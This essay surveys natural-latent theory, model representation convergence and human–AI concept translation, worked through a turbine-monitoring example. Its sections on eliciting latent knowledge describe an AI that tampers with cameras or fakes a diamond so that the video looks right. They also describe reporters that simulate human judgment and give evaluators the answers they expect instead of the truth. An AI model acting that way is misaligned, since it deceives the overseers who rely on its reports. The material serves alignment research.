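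The match between pictures and text was much looser. GeoWarP averaged 0.154 over 21 pairs of vision and language models, which would put about 770 of 5,000 captions closer to a picture than its own caption. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures, scored 0.0006, or about three captions. When the pictures and captions came from different datasets, GeoWarP averaged 0.236, so its success did not depend on hidden pairs in the data. The translations were usually right about the type of scene or object and wrong about the details, which fits Koepke and colleagues' results.

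Schnaus and colleagues could use the CKA of the two models to predict how well a translation would work, but calculating CKA requires paired examples. They know of no reliable way to tell from unpaired data alone whether two spaces are similar enough for translation to work.

### Shared world or shared training data?

Models may resemble one another because they describe the same world, or because they have similar designs and learned from overlapping data that people made. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that fully independent training data is unattainable for today's largest models, and says that how to separate these explanations is an open question. It offers some evidence that shared data is not the only cause. Vision models resemble language models even though one kind learned from pictures and the other from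 text, and vision models trained on very different collections also resemble each other. But people often photograph and write about the same things, so two datasets can reflect the same human emphasis even if they have no items in common.

Models can also score high because their designs are similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. Average CKA was 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for untrained models with random weights. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the apparent convergence comes from architecture. They did not apply a correction like Gröger and colleagues', and most of these models have embeddings with thousands of numbers, so chance may account for part of both figures. Still, the result shows that models can get a high uncorrected score without any learning.

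They also found that models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). If similarity came from representing reality correctly, we would expect models to be more alike on the problems they got right. Mathematics problems did show that pattern.

Scientific models provide a partial test, because many of them learn from simulations of physics rather than from human descriptions. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take a molecule as input in the form of a string of characters, while others use the positions of its atoms. Models that were better at predicting the energy of a material had representations more like those of the best model.

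Training data nevertheless mattered more than architecture. A model trained on small molecules differed from nearly all the models of its type trained on materials, including one with a very similar design. On structures unlike those in their training data, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information, which is a milder version of the problem with constant outputs.

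An experiment with simulated worlds could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could train networks of different designs on the same world, using different sensors and different rules for choosing what to record. If the world causes the convergence, corrected similarity should stay high as the overlap in data and design disappears. Researchers could also keep the design and recording rules fixed and change the world's laws. If shared data and design cause the convergence, the networks should remain similar even though their worlds differ.

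The translation theorem doesn't favor any of these explanations, because it assumes that both agents make the same predictions, for whatever reason. Two models may come close to meeting this assumption because they learned from the same web pages. The theorem's guarantee would then cover them, but not a system that learned to make different predictions from other data.

### Similarity scores, mediation and redundancy

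A high similarity score establishes neither of the conditions that Wentworth and Lorell require of a natural latent. When two text models read the same text, X and Y are identical, so every function of the text is trivially redundant, and a latent can mediate between X and Y only if it determines the whole text. Successful translation between text models therefore shows that they store similar information, but does not identify any variable as natural.

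Pictures and captions do provide two different observations, but a high score can still hide a failure of either condition. Suppose a vision model describes each picture with 101 independent features, and a language model describes each caption in the same way. One feature, which records whether the scene is indoors, is identical in both models and has a standard deviation of 10. The other 100 have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated across the two models. On a large sample, the CKA is

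100² / (100² + 100) ≈ 0.99,

because the measure gives most weight to the directions in which embeddings vary most. Yet the vision model's representation is far from redundant, since the caption model's embedding reveals only one of its 101 features.

If the other 100 features were also identical, the CKA would rise only from 0.99 to 1. Whether the scene is indoors would then be redundant, but it would be a poor mediator because it would not explain the dependence between 100 pairs of features. Even with a CKA close to zero, a shared feature could still be an exact natural latent. This could happen if it were the only shared feature and had a small standard deviation, while the unrelated features had large standard deviations.

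Similarity scores also cannot establish what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. For example, if boats nearly always appear on water, two models may agree on which pictures contain boats because both respond to boats, both respond to water, or one responds to boats and the other to water.

A literature search found no study that measures mediation and redundancy errors in separately trained networks. Redundancy would be easier to test than mediation. Researchers could take a candidate latent with finitely many values, such as a yes-or-no feature of a vision model, and train one predictor to predict it from the picture and another to predict it from the caption. Each predictor's average log loss in bits, measured on enough new examples, would give an approximate upper limit on the corresponding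 redundancy error. To test mediation, researchers would have to estimate how much the picture still helps to predict the caption once the latent is known. Even if the picture didn't improve one predictor's results, a better predictor might reveal a remaining dependence.

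## What do the guarantees say about translating concepts between humans and AI systems?

Suppose Alice is an engineer who watches a turbine through a camera, and an AI system, in Bob's role, monitors the same turbine through vibration sensors. X is the camera footage, and Y is the vibration record. Alice wants to read from the AI's internal state whether the rotor is cracked, because a cracked rotor can burst. Alice and the AI have both learned from past records how footage and vibration are related, so each has a model of X and Y, as the translation theorem requires.

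Let S be Alice's yes-or-no concept, "the rotor is sound", and let Λ be a latent in the AI's model. The inequality behind the theorem limits how uncertain S can be for someone who knows Λ:

H(S|Λ) ≤ I(X;Y|Λ) + H(S|X) + H(S|Y).

The first term on the right is the AI's mediation error, and the other two are the redundancy errors of Alice's concept. All three must come from the same probability distribution, which is why the assumption of equal predictions is needed.

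This bound is hard to use when failures are rare. If 1% of rotors are cracked, S has an entropy of only 0.081 bits. Someone who always answers "sound" without looking at anything is right 99% of the time, and their uncertainty about S is no more than 0.081 bits. The three errors must therefore add up to well under 0.081 bits for the bound to be informative about cracks.

### Do they divide the data in the same way?

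An engineer thinks of a turbine as a rotor, bearings and a casing, while a neural network receives long lists of numbers. An example from Wentworth and Lorell shows why it matters how a system is divided into parts. Two gas-filled pistons push against each other until their pressures are equal, but their temperatures may differ. The natural latent between the two pistons is the pressure alone, while between two separate regions inside one piston it is both the pressure and the temperature. If an AI's latent explained only what links the two pistons, it would have to determine the pressure but could omit the temperature, so an engineer might not be able to tell from it whether one piston was overheating.

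A division can also be too fine. One roll gives little evidence about a die's bias. Similarly, a single frame of film may give almost no evidence of a crack, although a minute of film shows a wobble.

This assumption is easier to meet than it seems, because Alice can choose the division herself as long as the AI makes predictions about both parts. The theorem then applies to any of the AI's latents that mediates between *her* X and Y, regardless of how its designers arranged the training data. If her division is a poor fit for the AI's latents, their mediation error will be large.

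X and Y can also be data that nobody is currently observing, such as an X-ray and an ultrasound scan of the rotor that no one has done yet.

### Do they make the same predictions?

A useful AI will usually predict some things better than Alice does. The theorem allows this, since it requires agreement only about X and Y. In the discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's paper, a reader argued optimistically that even an AI far more capable than people overall may predict some parts of the world only a little better than they do. If the theorem tolerates small differences in prediction, the reader concluded, the AI's latents for those parts must contain people's concepts, at least approximately.

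Wentworth accepted the reasoning but not the premise, because the theorem can fail when two agents' beliefs differ slightly. In the million-bit channel example from *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, the agents' beliefs diverge only modestly, but their latents are completely different.

The turbine example shows how this could matter for safety. Suppose Alice and the AI agree about sound rotors and about how often rotors crack. But when a rotor is cracked, the AI's predictions are ten bits better, meaning it gives the actual data about a thousand times the probability she does. Averaged over all turbines, its advantage is only 0.1 bits. On a long record, a test of average accuracy would rate the two as nearly equal, even though the AI predicts much better in the cases she is asking about.

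Total variation distance has the same weakness. Here the two distributions are at most 0.01 apart, so the disagreement raises the translation failure rate by at most one percentage point. But only one rotor in a hundred is cracked, so a translation could miss every crack and still stay within that limit. The optimistic argument therefore needs evidence that people and the AI predict about equally well on cracked rotors, not only on average.

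#### Reading the answer after the AI has looked

Another reader suggested a use for the theorem. Suppose Alice and the AI agree in advance about what two future inspections might show, and S is a function of the AI's latent. The AI could then examine the results, and Alice could read S from its updated latent without seeing the results herself. A function that holds without exception before the inspections will still do so afterwards, because evidence cannot make an impossible case possible.

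Wentworth warned that approximate relationships are less secure. If the function has an exception with a probability of one in a million, evidence that favours the exception by a million to one raises its probability to about one half. An inspection of a failing turbine could easily provide such evidence, since a long record contains far more than the 20 bits required.

Alice doesn't have to match the AI's predictions if she defines her concept by the data, for example by letting S mean "the X-ray shows no crack". S is then a function of X whatever she believes, and she can evaluate all three errors in the AI's distribution. H(S|X) is zero, so she only has to check whether the ultrasound also reveals S and whether the AI's latent mediates. But she learns only what the X-ray would show, which may differ from the state of the rotor if the X-ray machine is faulty.

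### Does the AI's latent mediate?

X and Y are often independent given at least one part of the AI's internal state. Suppose a network takes the film X as input and predicts the vibration Y, and all information from input to output passes through one layer. The prediction then depends on the film only through that layer, so X and Y are exactly independent given the layer's activations within the network's own distribution.

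But a copy of the film would also mediate. If the other conditions hold, Alice learns only that the answer is somewhere among thousands of numbers. A smaller mediator would help her more.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* uses an example to explain what someone could conclude from smaller parts of a network. Alice explains a series of die rolls by the die's bias, and a neural network makes the same predictions with internals that nobody understands. If particular directions in the network's activations mediate between the first 100 rolls and the next 100, they must encode the bias, possibly along with other information. If they can also be estimated from either batch alone, they contain little besides the bias.

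A nearly perfect mediator could still contain no information about cracks. Suppose the film and the vibration record share 1,000 bits of information, mostly about the turbine's speed and load. If some set of directions explains all but 0.1 bits, it accounts for 99.99% of the dependence. But the entropy of S is less than 0.1 bits, so the bound allows those directions to omit cracks entirely. For the same reason, a network could ignore cracks and have almost the same average training score.

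### Is the human concept redundant?

A large crack makes the rotor wobble, so both the film and the vibration record reveal it. A hairline crack may change the vibration without changing the film. If no crack affected the film, H(S|X) would be the full 0.081 bits and the guarantee would be vacuous. A latent that recorded only speed and load could mediate perfectly between X and Y, because the crack would not contribute to the dependence between them. The AI might still represent the crack to predict future vibration, but the theorem would not require it to.

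Noise causes a milder version of this problem. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) applies the redundancy errors of noisy Gaussian data to humans and AI, and concludes that each one's version of a shared concept contains something the other's data do not determine. The post leaves open how large this part is for concepts people care about, and when it is small enough to ignore.

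Redundancy also limits the guarantee's usefulness. If the film alone determines S, Alice could in principle get the answer by watching the film. Reading the AI's latent might save her the effort, or give her the result of an inspection she has not made, but she could learn the same thing by making that inspection herself. As a reader pointed out in the same discussion, people often care about things that ordinary sensors do not determine.

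### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine this harder case in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that operates a complicated building to protect a diamond. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. Another part searches for a sequence whose predicted video people would approve of. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera so that the video looks the same.

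To predict that a hacked camera will show a diamond, the model must represent the hacking in some way. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of how to train the model to report such facts *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

Searching for plans can destroy redundancy that holds in ordinary data. Suppose an AI also controls the turbine, and it looks for a plan after which the film will show a perfectly steady rotor. If one plan in a million produces a steady rotor, and one in 10,000 makes the camera show one whatever the rotor is doing, 99% of the plans that pass the test are fakes. The film might have been an excellent guide to the rotor's condition in past records, but it is a poor one once the AI selects plans by how the film will look.

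Installing more sensors, perhaps including cameras pointed at one another, could restore redundancy if the AI's plans left at least two sensors intact. Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors are worth having but don't want to depend on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool every sensor. People would also have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that was supposed to guard it.

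#### Two ways to give the right answers

Christiano and colleagues consider adding a *reporter*, a second output that answers questions in ordinary language using the same internal computation as the predictor. People would train it on situations simple enough that they are sure of the answers, and hope it stays accurate in situations they can't follow.

They test this idea by supposing that the AI and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by conditional probabilities. The AI's variables may be nothing like the people's. A reporter could then get every training question right in two ways. A *direct translator* finds whatever in the AI's net corresponds to the diamond and reports its state. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that.

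Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of contest entries, compares two worlds with identical videos. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. A human simulator must give the same answer in both worlds, while a direct translator can tell them apart. One entry therefore rewarded reporters for being sensitive to what was really happening.

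*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the 2021 work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The translation theorem shows that part of this map exists, but mainly the part where ELK is easiest. If the film determines S and people can interpret the film correctly, a human simulator and a direct translator give the same answer. If they disagree about a film, either people have misread it or it does not determine S, in which case redundancy fails and the theorem offers no guarantee.

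People can misread data that contain the answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that streams its camera and laser-scanner data to a human operator. The operator receives the same data as the drone but cannot interpret the scanner's point cloud. Similarly, sending Alice the vibration record would not help if she could not recognise a crack in it. Entropy does not measure this difficulty, because H(S|Y) is zero whether or not anyone can compute S from Y.

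#### What training on answers cannot ensure

Friedl and colleagues define ELK formally with causal diagrams. They call a variable latent if the people asking the questions cannot observe it directly, whether or not the AI can. The trainers can therefore reward an answer only according to what they do observe.

There is a proof that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. An agent that predicts how the evaluators will judge an answer gets the same feedback as an honest one whenever the evaluators are right. The two behave differently only when the evaluators would be wrong, and training with perfect feedback contains no such cases.

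The theorem does not establish how likely training is to produce the wrong kind of agent. It also does not rule out methods that use an agent's internal state as well as its answers. Mediation and redundancy could be useful for such methods because they are conditions on the internal variables.

### Finding, computing and checking a translation

Even if all four assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that some function maps the AI's latent to Alice's concept. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents, over which parts of the world.

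To find the function, Alice could collect turbines whose condition she knows and record the AI's latent for each. If the latent consists of 20 yes-or-no features, it has about a million possible values. Without further assumptions, she can't use the label for one value to infer the label for another, so she might need an example of nearly every value.

Someone identifying a concept from labeled examples would need far fewer labels if she had a short list of candidate concepts. Each well-chosen yes-or-no example can rule out about half the list, so ten could pick out one concept among a thousand. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that natural latents make up the list that lets people learn a new word from a handful of examples.

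The list would probably not be short. A reader of *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* objected that a complicated world contains natural latents at every scale, most of which nobody cares about. The reply was that some latents are natural over much larger parts of the world than others, which gives a way to rank them. That ranking might not help Alice much, because a hairline crack affects very little of the world until the rotor bursts.

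A function can also exist but be impractical to compute. An encrypted message and its public key determine the original text, but good encryption makes recovering it infeasible without the private key. If an AI's internal state stored the rotor's condition in a similarly scrambled form, H(S|Λ) could be zero and Alice still couldn't read the condition. This problem could arise without anyone designing such a code, because the theorem doesn't limit how complicated the function may be.

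To check a proposed translation, Alice needs cases where she knows the truth. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one cracked rotor in a thousand, she would need to test it on about 3,000 cracked rotors with no misses. If 1% of rotors are cracked, she would have to inspect around 300,000 turbines to find that many. The tests would also have to include cracks that the film hides, or a human simulator would pass them too.

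Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a follow-up approach that might need fewer known answers. By looking for unusual mechanisms behind predictions, it aims to separate those in which the diamond really stays in the vault from those in which it only appears to. For the turbine, this would mean checking whether the AI predicts a steady picture for the same reasons as when the rotor is known to be sound.

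#### Wentworth's warning about language models

When asked about applications to AI safety, Wentworth said that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to large language models is probably "very deeply confused" about natural abstractions, language and intelligence. Wentworth described a plan to develop a fuller theory of agents before putting it into practice.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* lists interpretability as a possible application, and its main example is a neural network. That network predicts rolls of a die, so Alice can say exactly what X and Y are and which latent explains them. The shared latent is harder to identify for a language model, which predicts text. If X and Y were two passages from a maintenance report, it might be the writer's style, the kind of turbine, or the writer's belief about the rotor, which could be wrong. The post describes natural latents as a low-level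 tool and says everyday concepts such as cars and trees are likely to be more complicated structures built from several of them.

### Could they simply talk?

Alice could also question the AI and let it question her. If they start with the same prior, Aumann's theorem guarantees agreement once their probabilities are common knowledge, but it does not say how long it takes to reach that point. Aaronson (2004), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, showed that the conversation can be surprisingly short. If Alice and the AI take turns announcing their current estimates of the probability that the rotor is sound, they need on the order of

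1/(δε²)

messages to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 1,000 messages, however long the film and the vibration record are. Messages of two bits each are enough.

The argument follows how the average squared estimate grows:

1. Alice announces an estimate *a*. The AI takes it into account and forms a new estimate *b*. Over all the situations in which Alice would announce *a*, the average of *b* is *a*.
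2. The average of *b*² is therefore larger than the average of *a*² by exactly the average of (*b* − *a*)².
3. If the two estimates still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, this increase is at least δε².
4. The same happens when the AI announces *b* and Alice responds. The estimates lie between 0 and 1, so their average square cannot exceed 1, and there can be at most 1/(δε²) such increases.

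Agreement does not mean that the estimates are accurate. Suppose the turbine is safe only if two valves are in the same position, and each valve is equally likely to be open or closed, independently of the other. Alice sees one valve and the AI detects the other. Each estimates a 50% chance that the turbine is safe, so they agree before exchanging any messages. If either reported the position of its valve, both would know whether the turbine is safe. A human simulator would also agree with Alice immediately, because it would repeat what she already believed.

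Aaronson assumes that both sides are honest, have the same prior, and know what the other could have observed in each possible state of the world. The common prior removes much of the translation problem. As Aaronson notes, it would include shared probabilities for every way of interpreting an ambiguous sentence, so Alice and the AI would already agree on how likely each meaning of "safe" is.

Computing the estimates is another obstacle. Aaronson shows that agents with limited computing power can imitate the conversation in a number of steps that does not grow with the size of their data. But that number is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), a quantity that equals a billion when ε = δ = 0.1. Aaronson calls the procedure impractical and expects better ones exist.

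#### Different priors

A human and an AI are unlikely to start with the same prior. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, extends Aaronson's analysis to agents whose priors differ. The agents first exchange messages until their beliefs are consistent with some common prior, and then continue with Aaronson's method. For two agents and one question, this takes on the order of

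D + 1/(ε²δ²)

messages, where D is the number of possible states of the world that the question could depend on. If the turbine's safety depends on 40 yes-or-no facts, D is about a trillion. The length of the record no longer matters in Aaronson's part of the conversation, but the number of possible states matters a great deal in the part that comes before it.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) also proves lower bounds. In the worst case, N agents who must agree on M questions need to exchange at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, however much computing power they have. This bound doubles when the number of questions doubles and quadruples when the number of agents doubles.

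This general bound does not include D. A stronger bound does, but it applies only to conversations in which the agents first construct a common prior in a particular way and no single bit changes their beliefs too sharply. Its main term is MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures how far apart the priors are. When the agents start with different beliefs, this method therefore requires a lot of communication in large worlds, but another method might need less.

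Nayebi's summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, adds that when agents with limited computing power have to agree about rare events, such as cracked rotors, the resources they need can grow exponentially with D. It recommends concentrating on the states that matter most for safety instead of trying to cover them all.

A reader of the summary proposed using natural latents to reduce D, and Nayebi agreed that the two ideas fit together. If the 40 facts about the turbine affected its safety only through three yes-or-no latents, Alice and the AI would have eight states to discuss instead of a trillion. They would first have to find the latents and establish that they both meant the same thing by them.
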